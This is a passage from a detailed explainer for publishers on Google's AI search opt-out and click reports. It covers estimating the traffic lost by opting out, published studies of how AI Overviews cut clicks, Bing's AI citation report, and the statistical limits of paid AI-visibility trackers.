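Google doesn't yet offer a control for single pages, and has until 3 March 2027 to provide one in the UK. Owners also can't choose which features to opt out of. Abu-Fadel reported that Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a trade body, complained about this in the autumn. A publisher that gets few AI clicks from Discover might want to opt out of only the AI features there, but the control covers Search too.

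Google tells site owners to expect a change to the opt-out setting to take a few days, and longer for some content because its systems keep stored copies. But in the one detailed public test, a site disappeared from AI answers within an hour and returned almost as quickly when its owner reversed the setting. Opting out may therefore be easier to undo than owners expect.

### Calculating the net change

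The first step is to add up the AI clicks from the Search and Discover reports. Wilson-Beales describes this total as the traffic "exposed" if a publisher opts out. The change in traffic also depends on how many people reach the site another way:

**Net change = clicks recovered through ordinary links − AI clicks given up**

A site that gets 10,000 clicks a month from Google, 2,000 of them from AI features, gives up those 2,000 clicks if it opts out. The recovery rate is the share of those clicks that it recovers.

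| Recovery rate | Clicks recovered | Net change | New monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −2,000 | 8,000 |
| 25% | 500 | −1,500 | 8,500 |
| 50% | 1,000 | −1,000 | 9,000 |
| 75% | 1,500 | −500 | 9,500 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 120% | 2,400 | +400 | 10,400 |

The site would break even only if clicks on its ordinary links rose from 8,000 to 10,000. That 25% increase would be large for links whose positions haven't changed.

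The recovery rate depends on how high the page ranks in ordinary results and which AI feature its clicks come from. A reader who can't click the wine-stain guide in an AI Overview may well click it if it's the first ordinary result below, but almost nobody will if it's on the third page of results. A reader in AI Mode would have to start another search to find an ordinary link. If half of the 2,000 AI clicks come from AI Mode and none of those readers search again, the recovery rate can't exceed 50% unless the site's ordinary links also attract people who don't click its AI links now. The owner can't adjust for this precisely because the Search report combines AI Mode with AI Overviews.

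A rate above 100% would require new readers who currently get what they need from the AI answer and don't click through. There are many such people. In a randomised study described in ProMarket, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. But that study compared searches with and without an overview, and opting out doesn't remove the overview. Most people who were satisfied with an answer about blotting and cold water will be just as satisfied when Google bases it on a competitor's guide. The site has a better chance of winning readers back if its material is hard to replace, such as original test results, and the overview is noticeably worse without it.

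Clicks also differ in value. If a newspaper knows from its UK analytics how often visitors from AI features subscribe, it can use subscriptions instead of clicks in the formula.

### The one-site test that found 21%

In the autumn of 2026, Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter about search, opted his own site out of Google's AI search features for 28 days and then opted it back in. He published the results in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) on 5 November, almost a month before Google released click data.

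The site's AI impressions fell to zero from between 500 and 1,000 a day, which had been about 10% of all its impressions in Google Search. For at least one search, the site kept its first place in the ordinary results, but three links to it disappeared from the AI answer.

Shepard couldn't see AI clicks, so he estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks while it was excluded and while it was included. He put the AI click-through rate at about 0.9%, with a reasonable range of 0.7% to 1.1%, compared with around 0.4% for the site overall. AI features accounted for a tenth of the site's impressions and about 21% of its clicks.

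Shepard also found that a site's ordinary links had a click-through rate about 2.3% higher, in relative terms, when the site appeared in AI answers. The effect was strongest for pages with the most AI visibility. He calls this a "halo effect" and suggests that people trust a site more when they see it twice. Adding these extra clicks brought his estimate of AI features' contribution to 23%.

If the halo effect is real, a site that opts out also loses some of its ordinary clicks. The site in the example above would lose a few of these in addition to its 2,000 AI clicks, so its recovery rate would be below zero.

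These percentages are based on small numbers. At a rate of 0.9%, 500 to 1,000 impressions a day produce about five to nine clicks. Shepard's range for the click-through rate corresponds to about 16% to 26% of the site's clicks. The halo effect amounts to less than one click a day, and ordinary clicks on a site of this size vary by more than that from month to month by chance.

The halo may also be a by-product of Shepard's method, because he had to estimate the AI clicks before he could work out the ordinary ones. If the true AI click-through rate was 1% rather than 0.9%, which is well within his range, he would have counted some AI clicks as ordinary clicks. These miscounted clicks would be most numerous on the pages with the most AI visibility, which is the pattern he found.

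If some readers lost from AI features come back through ordinary links, total clicks fall by less than the number that came from AI features. Shepard doesn't explain whether his statistical analysis accounted for this. If it didn't, his 21% is closer to the net loss than to the share of clicks that came from AI features. It would also already include any halo effect, so adding another 2% would count those clicks twice.

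Shepard warns against applying his result to other sites, and says he had worked to make his own site attractive to AI features. He reported no comparison group, so a change in demand or in Google's rankings during those 28 days could have affected the result. The test shows that the control works quickly and can be reversed, and that a site that does well in AI answers can lose a lot by opting out. Site owners can now get a better figure for their own AI clicks than 21% from the report.

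### A better test on part of a site

The reports still don't contain the recovery rate. An owner can estimate it by excluding one folder and leaving a similar one alone:

1. Choose two folders with similar subjects, traffic and AI clicks, and register each as a property. Toss a coin to decide which one to exclude.
2. Save at least two months of clicks and AI clicks for both.
3. Exclude the chosen folder, and check that the other still has the "include" setting.
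4. Wait until the AI impressions of the excluded folder reach zero, and start counting from there.
5. Run the test for at least a month, and avoid publishing much more in one folder than in the other.
6. Compare the total clicks of the two folders in the overall report, with the search type set to "Web".
7. Include the folder again and see whether its clicks return. If there is time, exclude the other one and repeat the test.

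Suppose a newspaper tries this with its recipe and gardening folders:

| | Monthly clicks before | Of which AI clicks | Monthly clicks during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes (excluded) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,800 |
| Gardening (included) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 9,600 |

Recipes lost 1,200 clicks, but gardening lost 400 without opting out, perhaps because fewer people were searching that month. Without the opt-out, recipes would probably also have had about 9,600 clicks, including 1,920 from AI features. Opting out therefore reduced recipe clicks by about 800, so ordinary links recovered about 1,120 of the 1,920, or 58%. An owner who looked only at the recipes would have calculated 40%.

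The two folders shouldn't cover the same questions. If the carpet-cleaning firm excluded its wool guides and kept its stain guides, Google might link to a stain guide in answers where it used to link to a wool guide. The included folder would then gain clicks because of the test, and the firm's overall loss would look larger than it was.

Small sites will struggle to get a clear answer. If a folder gets 200 clicks a month, 40 of them from AI features, and recovers half of those 40 after opting out, the net loss is 20 clicks. Chance could easily produce a difference that size. The site's owner can extend the test to several months or accept that the site has too few clicks for the test to settle the question.

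Discover's main totals may or may not include AI clicks, so a fall in them could be a net loss of clicks or a loss of ordinary clicks alone. A publisher with its own analytics can instead count all visits from Google to each folder, though it may not be able to tell which came from Discover.

### The possible loss of Top Stories

News publishers that opt out may also lose their place in the Top Stories box whenever it appears inside an AI Overview. Southern (2026) reported this on 28 July in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

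The claim comes from John Shehata, founder of the tracking company NewzDash. For trending news, NewzDash reports that the box appeared inside the AI Overview in 15.5% of the US results that had one and 17.46% of those in the UK, but it didn't publish its sample sizes or dates. Shehata thinks the opt-out control "will likely remove publishers" from these boxes. Search Engine Journal points out that he is inferring this from where the box appears. Google doesn't say on its help page how it treats an ordinary feature inside an AI one.

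NewzDash also found that no results page had both versions of the box. If Shehata is right, a reader who sees Top Stories in the overview won't find a second box further down with the excluded newspaper's headline. The newspaper would have to reach that reader through an ordinary link, which is harder for a breaking story than for a recipe.

The calculation depends on whether Google counts clicks on these headlines as AI clicks. If a newspaper gets 500 of them a month and Google counts them, they're already part of its 2,000 AI clicks. If Google doesn't count them, 2,500 clicks a month are at risk. The most direct test would be to exclude one news folder for a few weeks and check whether its stories still appear in such boxes. NewzDash has said it plans to run its own test of the effect.

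Until someone does, a news publisher would be wise to treat the loss as likely when it estimates the effect of opting out, and to start with a folder that rarely appears in Top Stories.

### Why publishers disagree

During a panel at a London conference on 30 June, senior publishers heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them used the control (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). Prorata, a company co-founded by one of the speakers, sponsored the panel.

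One argument for opting out is that AI answers built on a publisher's work can replace visits to its site, and the publisher gets a few clicks in return for supplying the material. Another is that opting out gives publishers bargaining power, because Google has more reason to pay for content they can withhold. David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers concerned with AI standards, thinks Google is trying to send just enough traffic for publishers to stay in voluntarily, so that it doesn't have to offer them anything else.

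For some publishers, the decision already involves money. Google is testing payments to publishers whose content contributes significantly to its AI answers, and the trade publication Digiday found that Google had approached at least dozens of them. In *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?*, Wilson-Beales (2026) reports an executive's warning that accepting could weaken a publisher in later negotiations, because Google could say it had already paid. Another source said the early sums were small compared with advertising revenue. According to Tobitt, Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers who opt out of AI Overviews from its pilot AI deals, so those publishers would lose the payments as well as the clicks.

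Both arguments for leaving are weaker for a publisher acting alone. Google can answer a question about wine stains from dozens of other sites, so losing one doesn't hurt Google or stop the answer from replacing visits. A financial newspaper with exclusive data has more leverage, although other sites may repeat its findings. A large group of publishers leaving together would have even more, but the first to leave would lose out while the others picked up its links.

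Spencer Cohen of the University of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London argue that an opt-out from AI Overviews neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. Their paper discloses that Davies was a software engineer at Google until 2022, according to Search Engine Journal.

Publishers who don't opt out mostly fear disappearing from the places where people now read. Carly Steven, who runs ecommerce at the Daily Mail, said it still matters to be "on the surfaces where users are". Rahul Jain, whose company Noble helps brands appear in AI answers and so gains if they stay in, argues that opting out will hurt most publishers more than it helps them. A link may also have some value if people don't click it but remember the name and return later. Neither the AI reports nor a test on one folder would measure much of that value.

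Based on clicks, staying in is the better choice for most sites that get a substantial share of their clicks from AI features, at least until a test shows a high recovery rate. A site with many AI impressions but hardly any AI clicks has much less to lose by opting out, so its publisher can decide mainly on grounds of principle or bargaining.

There seems to be no public count of how many sites have opted out. Two publishers have described their approach, though their accounts can't show what millions of other site owners have done. In the autumn, Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher of Trusted Reviews, said "Everyone is holding off" until the click data arrived, and expected few to experiment around Black Friday. Josh Muncke of The Economist Group, who had been on the June panel, said his team hadn't tried the control yet.

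According to PPC Land, Google must give the CMA data on publishers' use of the control by 3 January 2027, and the CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary. This first report covers the six months to 3 December 2026. Google released its click data only two days before that period ended, so low use of the control would mostly reflect decisions publishers made without knowing how many clicks they could lose.

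## Why the reports cannot show lost traffic

The AI reports count the clicks a site received. Publishers mainly complain about losing clicks from people who read an AI answer and left, but who would have opened a website if Google hadn't shown the answer. On the day Google released the click data, Wilson-Beales warned that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. Outside researchers have tried to measure this in other ways, and Google disputes that traffic has fallen overall.

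### How every AI figure can rise while traffic falls

Suppose 10,000 people a month search for help with wine stains, and the carpet-cleaning firm's guide appears among the ordinary links every time. Without an AI Overview, 5% of them click that link. With an overview that links to the guide, only 1% click the ordinary link, and a few click the overview's link instead. Between June and November, overviews become much more common and Google makes their links easier to notice.

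| | June | November |
|---|---|---|
| AI impressions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| AI clicks | 10 | 80 |
| AI click-through rate | 1% | 1.6% |
| Clicks on the ordinary link | 460 | 300 |
| **Total clicks** | **470** | **380** |
| Total clicks if Google had shown no overviews | 500 | 500 |

All three figures in the firm's AI report went up, but the guide lost 19% of its clicks. The overall report would show this drop but not its cause. The firm would see the same figures if overviews had taken no clicks and the guide had dropped a few places in the ordinary results. Only the last row distinguishes the two explanations, and nobody can record it because it counts clicks that didn't happen.

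Some losses don't appear in the AI report. If an AI overview links only to a site's competitors, the site gets no AI impressions, but it still loses clicks on its ordinary link from people who are satisfied with the overview's answer.

Older data rarely help, because as of December 2026 the overall report goes back only to August 2025, more than a year after AI Overviews launched. A site owner who saved earlier figures can compare them with recent ones, but demand, rankings and competitors will have changed too.

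### An experiment that hid the overviews

The most direct way to estimate the loss is to hide AI Overviews from some people at random and compare their clicks with other people's. Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Each participant installed a Chrome extension on a desktop computer.

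For up to two weeks, the extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure.

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the second group. The researchers could therefore compare the same kind of search with and without one:

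| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, if Google had an overview to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search, if it had none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Searches with no click, if Google had an overview to show | 72% | 54% |

AI Overviews reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. The 39.8% figure in ProMarket comes from Agarwal and Sen's June revision of the same paper, according to PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen counted unpaid clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the results page, so clicks on links inside the overview already offset part of the loss.

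The 38% applies only to searches with an overview, about 42% of the total. Across all searches, people who saw overviews as usual clicked 19% less often than people who didn't see them.

The loss came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews further down made no measurable difference, although Google may put them there for different kinds of search. With an overview at the top, the first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. A site that ranks first may therefore lose more clicks than one that ranks sixth.

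Agarwal and Sen registered their experiment in advance in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, with a plan for three groups and about 1,500 people. Random assignment removes the main selection effect because the groups being compared made the same kinds of search. But the participants were paid volunteers who browsed fairly often, and the experiment didn't cover phones. The AI Mode group made only 0.36 clicks per search, but so many members left or bypassed the extension that the rest were no longer a random group.

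### Wikipedia before and after the launch

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used the uneven launch of Google's AI Overviews as a substitute for an experiment. In 2024, AI Overviews were a standard part of Google Search in the United States but not in Germany or France. The researchers compared search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the German and French versions of the same articles from December 2023 to December 2024, using about 500,000 pairs of articles for each comparison.

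Before May 2024, the average English article in the German comparison got 4,222 visits a month from search engines. From May onwards it got 3,559, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. After allowing for the decline that both languages shared, English traffic was 5.45% lower than expected. In the French comparison, it was 4.82% lower. Attributing the whole 15.7% fall to AI Overviews would have made the loss look nearly three times as large as the 5.45% estimate.

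The method assumes that, without AI Overviews, traffic in the two languages would have changed at the same rate. The researchers tested this by pretending that the launch had happened in March 2024, and found no significant effect. But the size of the estimate depends on the language chosen. A comparison with Japanese, over a shorter period, gave a fall of 16.53%, which the researchers treat only as support for the direction of the effect because Japanese Wikipedia's readers are less similar.

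The loss should be smaller than in the experiment because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and most searches there had no overview. If the whole loss came from American readers, their visits fell by around 13%. Wikipedia may also differ from other sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Google links to Reddit unusually often in overviews, so some sites may gain from them.

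### Comparisons between different searches

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center compared searches that had an AI Overview with searches that didn't. They analysed 68,879 different searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

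Google showed overviews more often for long searches and questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a cup might not have clicked anything even without an overview. The gap in clicks remained after the researchers accounted for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits. But they couldn't observe what people wanted, and they say their data can't establish a cause.

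The experiment gives a rough idea of how much the kind of search matters. With overviews hidden, people made an average of 0.61 clicks per search on searches that would have shown an overview and 0.66 on the rest. That difference of about 8% is much smaller than the 38% drop in clicks from showing the overviews. If the same was true of Pew's sample, most of its gap came from the overviews rather than from the kinds of search that trigger them.

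The marketing agency Seer Interactive has a much larger sample but a weaker comparison. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 53 brands and 5.47 million search terms from January 2025 to February 2026. It gives these click-through rates for unpaid results:

| | January 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with an AI Overview | 3.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
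| Searches without one | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

Seer sorted the search terms by whether they had an overview in its latest check, and applied that label to every earlier month. A term that got its first overview in autumn 2025 therefore counts as having had one in January. This may be why the first group began with the higher rate.

Seer suggests that the second row rises because overviews take over quick questions, so the remaining searches come from people who are more likely to click. This could explain a gap between the groups, but it explains a rise within one group less well, because no term changes groups when the labels are fixed.

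If Seer took its impressions from Search Console, Google's long-running logging error makes the December and February rates unreliable, and part of the apparent recovery may not be real. The figures have also changed between editions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the rate for July 2025 was 0.57% in earlier data and 1.8% in the new chart.

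Seer also found that, per million impressions on informational searches, brands got about 20,700 clicks if the overview linked to them, 9,400 if it didn't and 33,500 if there was no overview. The links may not have caused all of the difference between the first two figures, because Google may choose well-known or highly ranked sites that people would have clicked more often anyway.

One change in Seer's data resembles the wine-stain example. Between September and November 2025, impressions on informational searches where the overview linked to the brand rose from 15.8 million to 39.5 million, while clicks fell from about 399,000 to 302,000. Seer doesn't know whether the brands had earned more links or Google had changed how it chose sources, and the logging error may have inflated the impression count.

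### Google's claims about total traffic

Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total unpaid clicks from Search to websites were "relatively stable year-over-year". She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier, meaning clicks after which people don't quickly go back.

She said this was because people now search more, ask longer questions and see more links. She accepted that someone who asks for the date of the next full moon may not click. She also said that some sites were losing visitors, even though the total was stable, because traffic was moving to others, including those with forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts.

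Reid blamed reports of dramatic declines on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that came before the AI features. She didn't name the reports. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cited one outside estimate from the time, by the data company Similarweb, that worldwide search traffic had fallen by 15% in a year. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told investors in July 2025 that AI features led people to search more as they learned what Search could do, according to MediaPost.

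In July 2026, Fox claimed that AI features were sending billions of clicks a week, a claim Loew repeated in December. Fox also wrote in July that Search as a whole was still sending "billions of clicks" to websites every day. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Google wasn't claiming to send more clicks than before.

Stable totals are compatible with the experiment's results if people search more. With 0.52 clicks per search instead of 0.64, Google would send websites the same number of clicks if people made 23% more searches. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their estimate was imprecise. They also couldn't test Pichai's claim properly, because a habit of searching more could take months to form and wouldn't disappear after two weeks without the overviews.

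Each of Google's claims would need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Total clicks are stable | Yearly totals since before May 2024, counted in the same way, with the number of searches |
| Clicks are of higher quality | The time limit for "quickly", and the number of clicks on either side of it in each year |
| AI features make people search more | A comparison with a random group that goes without them for many months |
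| AI features send billions of clicks a week | The exact number, what counts as a click, and how many of those people would otherwise have clicked an ordinary link |

Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* criticised Reid's post for giving no data. The data matters because the average quality of clicks can improve without any site gaining a reader. Suppose 100 people open the wine-stain guide and 30 go straight back because they wanted only one fact. If an AI answer stops 25 of those 30 from clicking, the share of quality clicks rises from 70% to 93%, but the guide still has 70 interested readers.

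"Billions" is also too vague to show a rise or a fall. In an older blog post responding to an earlier dispute about searches that end without a click, Google already gave the daily figure as billions. The number could have fallen from nine billion to two billion a day since then, and "billions" would still be accurate. Southern noted that the share of clicks coming from AI features can't be worked out from the daily and weekly figures. If each figure is between two and nine billion, that share could be anywhere from 3% to 64%.

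### What one site's figures can support

An owner can see how many clicks the AI links brought and whether total clicks from Search rose or fell. Comparing similar pages can suggest why. Suppose the carpet-cleaning firm's ten guides with the most AI impressions lost 30% of their total clicks in a year, while ten others with few AI impressions lost 5%. If a separate rank-tracking tool shows that none of the twenty pages changed position in the ordinary results, AI Overviews are a plausible cause.

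The 25-point difference still doesn't measure the loss. Guides with many AI impressions probably answer simpler questions, which people may now ask ChatGPT instead of Google. The other ten guides may also have lost clicks to overviews that don't link to them.

Applying the experiment's average to a single site doesn't show its loss either. In the wine-stain example, the guide got 380 clicks in November. An owner who assumed that AI Overviews had reduced its clicks by 38% would calculate a loss of 233. The 19% figure for all searches would give a loss of 89. The true loss in the example is 120, which the owner has no way of knowing.

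Opting out also doesn't show how much traffic a site has lost since Google introduced AI Overviews, because people still see the AI answers. A test like Shepard's measures only what a site gains from having links in those answers.

Measuring that loss requires withholding the AI answer from a random group of people, which a site owner can't do because Google controls the results page. Researchers can do this with a browser extension, but they can estimate the loss only for websites in general. Agarwal and Sen recorded about 70,000 searches in the two groups they compared, and very few of those would have brought up any one carpet-cleaning firm. Google could run the same test on a small share of all its users, including those on phones, and estimate the effect for any site with enough traffic.

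## Checking the figures against Bing's report and paid trackers

Google's AI reports cover only Google, and they don't name the other sites in an answer. A site owner who wants a wider view can use Microsoft's free report on its own AI services, or pay for a tracker that asks several AI services questions and records the answers.

### What Microsoft counts

In February 2026, Microsoft added an AI Performance report to Bing Webmaster Tools, its counterpart to Google's Search Console. The report counts citations, the times an AI answer shows a page from the site as a source. According to Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview*, it covers the AI assistant Copilot, AI summaries in Bing and some partner services. Practical Ecommerce points out that site owners can't filter the report by service or see who the partners are.

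Site owners can see total citations, citations for each page and the average number of different pages cited per day, but not where in an answer a citation appeared. They also get a sample of "grounding queries", the phrases the AI used to find its sources. These probably aren't what people typed. Search Engine Roundtable suggests that Copilot breaks a long question into shorter searches. If someone asks Copilot about a week-old wine stain and an angry landlord, a carpet-cleaning firm cited in the answer might see only "old red wine stain wool".

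Microsoft began adding four features on 16 June 2026 and describes them in *New AI Visibility Insights in Bing Webmaster Tools*. Intents sorts grounding queries by purpose, such as research or shopping, and Topics groups them by subject. Compare overlays an earlier period on the chart. Citation share is the site's percentage of all citations displayed in answers for one grounding query.

Suppose answers based on "red wine wool carpet" display 400 citations, and 60 of them, or 15%, are to the firm. For "wool carpet cleaner Leeds", the firm has 10 of 20 citations, or 50%. Averaging the two shares gives 32.5%, but the firm has 70 of the 420 citations overall, or about 17%. A site can also appear in every answer and still have a low share. If each answer cites five different sites once each, that site's share is 20%.

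In October Microsoft began testing Topics Portfolio, which estimates how many citations and sites each topic has. It also lists grounding queries whose answers cite other sites but not the owner's. Schwartz (2026) noted in *Topics Portfolio In Bing Webmaster Tools AI Performance Reports* that the report still had no click data.

| | Google's AI reports | Bing's AI Performance report |
|---|---|---|
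| What is counted | Links shown to people in Google's AI features | Citations in Copilot, Bing's AI summaries and partner services |
| Clicks | Yes, since 1 December 2026 | None as of October 2026 |
| Searches | Query groups, announced on 1 December but not yet live that day | A sample of grounding queries, with intents and topics |
| Share | AI impression share in broad bands, also announced but not yet live | Citation share for each grounding query |
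| Access by API | No, as of 1 December 2026 | Not at launch; Microsoft said it was on its "backlog" |

Microsoft's web analytics tool, Clarity, has a separate Citations dashboard that includes trends in visits from AI services, according to Microsoft's *Understand Your Influence in AI Answers*. The site's owner has to install Clarity's tracking code first.

Many consultants saw their Bing figures jump on 1 June 2026. According to the software vendor PinMeTo, Microsoft said that the jump came from filling in missing data and that AI answers weren't citing the sites more often. A site owner who compares May with June may therefore see growth that didn't happen.

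### Why a citation isn't an AI impression

Google counts an impression for a link in an AI Overview only when a person can see the link. Microsoft counts citations "displayed as sources" but doesn't say whether a source counts if the reader has to open a list to see it. If 50 of 1,000 people open the list, Google would record 50 impressions, but Microsoft might record 50 citations or 1,000.

Google's chart also adds only one impression when an AI Overview links to three of the firm's pages. Microsoft's description suggests that Bing would count three citations, though it gives no example.

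AI services also differ in how many sources they cite. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Sielinski sent the same questions about consumer products to three services. The median answer had 36 to 40 citations in Gemini, depending on the subject, and 5 to 7 in OpenAI's SearchGPT. Sielinski, who works at the company IQRush, concluded that raw citation counts can't be compared across services.

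If the firm has 3,000 Bing citations and 1,500 Google AI impressions, it isn't necessarily twice as visible in Microsoft's services as in Google's, and adding the two figures gives no useful total. The owner can still compare each figure with earlier ones from the same report, or compare the order of pages in the two reports. If the wine-stain guide tops Google's report and the price list tops Bing's, the grounding queries may help explain why.

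### How paid trackers work

A paid tracker starts with a fixed list of prompts, such as 100 questions about carpet care. It sends them to ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Mode or other services and records which sites the answers link to and which brands they mention. If the answers to 12 of the 100 prompts link to the carpet-cleaning firm, the tracker reports 12% visibility.

That figure is an estimate from a sample. Even if the 100 prompts were a random selection of everything people ask about carpets, the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 20%. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the width of that interval. For example, 48 links from 400 prompts would still give an estimate of 12%, but with an interval of about 9% to 16%.

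Differences between competitors are uncertain for the same reason. In a sample of 200 SearchGPT queries about running gear, Sielinski found that the website Tom's Guide had about 9.5% of the citations (95% interval roughly 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World had 6% (roughly 4% to 8%). The margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, slightly more than the 3.5-point gap, so Runner's World could have been level with Tom's Guide or even ahead.

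These intervals assume a random sample, but trackers can't draw one without a full record of what people ask. Researchers face the same problem. Sielinski had ChatGPT write his queries, while *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) based its queries on the related questions that Google suggests. Neither method shows how often people ask each question. The 12 prompts that lead to the firm might represent 2% of real questions about carpets or 40%, and the tracker would report 12% either way. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

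The choice of prompts can also make AI services look more consistent than they are. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity (an AI search service) 200 prompts asking for lists of things such as products or treatments. They ran each prompt 50 times per service in each of two countries. The answers varied less for prompts they had written themselves than for prompts from existing collections, one of which contains real conversations with ChatGPT.

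### How much the answers change between runs

Schulte and colleagues sent 32 German-language prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Mode, up to ten times each. They compared pairs of answers from the same 24 hours by dividing the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources across the two. The average overlap was between 32% and 43%, depending on the subject. For AI Mode alone, it was 32%. Schulte is also affiliated with a company, Aurora Intelligence.

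An overlap of a third means that about half of one answer's sources return in the next. For example, if two answers cite ten sources each and share five, they have 15 different sources between them, so the overlap is 33%. Answers from consecutive days overlapped by about the same amount, which suggests that most of the variation is due to chance rather than changes on the web.

This can make a tracker show false trends. Suppose 24 of the 100 prompts each have an even chance of producing a link to the firm, and the other 76 never do. The average result is 12%, but individual runs will usually fall between 7% and 17%. Two runs will differ by at least five percentage points about one time in five. A tracker that ran its list once a month could report a rise from 10% to 15% when nothing had changed.

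Running each prompt several times reduces this problem. Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs a day for tracking brands and eight for tracking sources. Eight runs are usually enough to distinguish a site that almost always appears from one that rarely does. But a site with an even chance of appearing in each run could easily turn up in two of the eight or in six.

Running the same prompts repeatedly also doesn't make up for a short list of prompts. In the extreme case, 12 of the 100 prompts always lead to the firm and the other 88 never do. Running each prompt eight times gives 800 answers but still covers only 100 questions, so the interval is still 7% to 20%.

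Rankings within an answer are even harder to measure. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt from the same service listed different items first 32% of the time. When two items were close rivals for first place, eight runs were enough to identify the more frequent winner only about half the time, and 25 runs only 60% of the time. A single screenshot is therefore far too little evidence to claim that an assistant recommends a particular carpet cleaner first.

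Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) also found, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, that the sources in Google's AI Overviews changed more between two runs of the same search than ordinary results did. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared overviews for searches that recurred on different days, and only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same set of pages. That test is very strict, because one changed link out of ten counts as a mismatch. The searches came from Google Trends, where the news behind a search may change from day to day.

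Results for specialist subjects may vary even more between runs. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that results varied considerably more for small communities than for large ones. If the same is true elsewhere, a carpet-cleaning firm would need to repeat its searches more times than a phone company to get a reliable figure.

A single day's sample can also mislead, even when it is large. Sielinski found that National Geographic had 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders on the first of nine days, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%, and close to zero on the other eight. The interval reflected only the variation within that day's sample, not changes from day to day.

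### Why one service can't stand in for another

Some differences between services remain no matter how often a tracker repeats its prompts. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time, while Perplexity didn't mention it in any of 100 answers.

Two services from the same company can also cite different sources. A tracker might query Gemini because its API is easy to use, then present the results as visibility "in Google's AI". Grossman and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with AI Overviews on thousands of searches in December 2025. The average overlap in sources was 11%, or about two shared sources when each answer has ten. A site owner who wants to know about AI Overviews therefore needs a tracker that records them.

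### What each source can add

A tracker's main advantage is that it keeps the whole answer. The firm can see which competitors appear and whether an answer mentions the firm without linking to it, which would add nothing to its AI impressions. It can also check whether the answer gives the right prices and opening hours. A tracker can cover assistants that have no report for site owners, and it can separate AI Overviews from AI Mode, which Google's Search report doesn't do.

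Links and recommendations should be counted separately. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers citing the same sources still often listed different items. For example, ChatGPT might use the firm's wine-stain guide as a source and then recommend three other carpet cleaners.

Google's reports record what real people saw and clicked, whereas trackers typically send isolated questions from an automated account or an anonymous browser. Trackers therefore miss much of the effect of location, personal history and follow-up questions, and they can't measure how many people asked a question. Bing's figures also come from real use. Microsoft promotes Clarity by contrasting the actual queries it shows with the "query proxies and simulations" in other tools. The contrast is fair, but Clarity's queries come from Microsoft's AI services and its partners, not from Google's services.

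When the sources disagree, the difference can help narrow down the cause of a change. Suppose the firm's AI impressions fall from 500 to 300 a month, while a tracker that runs each prompt eight times a day finds links to the firm as often as before. Fewer people may be asking about carpets, Google may have moved the firm's links behind a button, or the tracker may not include the questions where the firm lost its place. If the tracker's figure had also fallen, and a rug shop now appeared in the answers where the firm used to be, competition would be the more likely explanation.

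Before paying for a tracker, an owner should ask where its prompts come from, how many there are, how often it runs each one, and whether the answers come from the public website or an API. The owner should also ask whether the vendor publishes a margin of error. If it doesn't, the owner can ask for two runs of the same prompts on the same day. The difference between the results gives a rough idea of how large a monthly change must be to mean anything.

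## What UK law requires, and how far Google meets it

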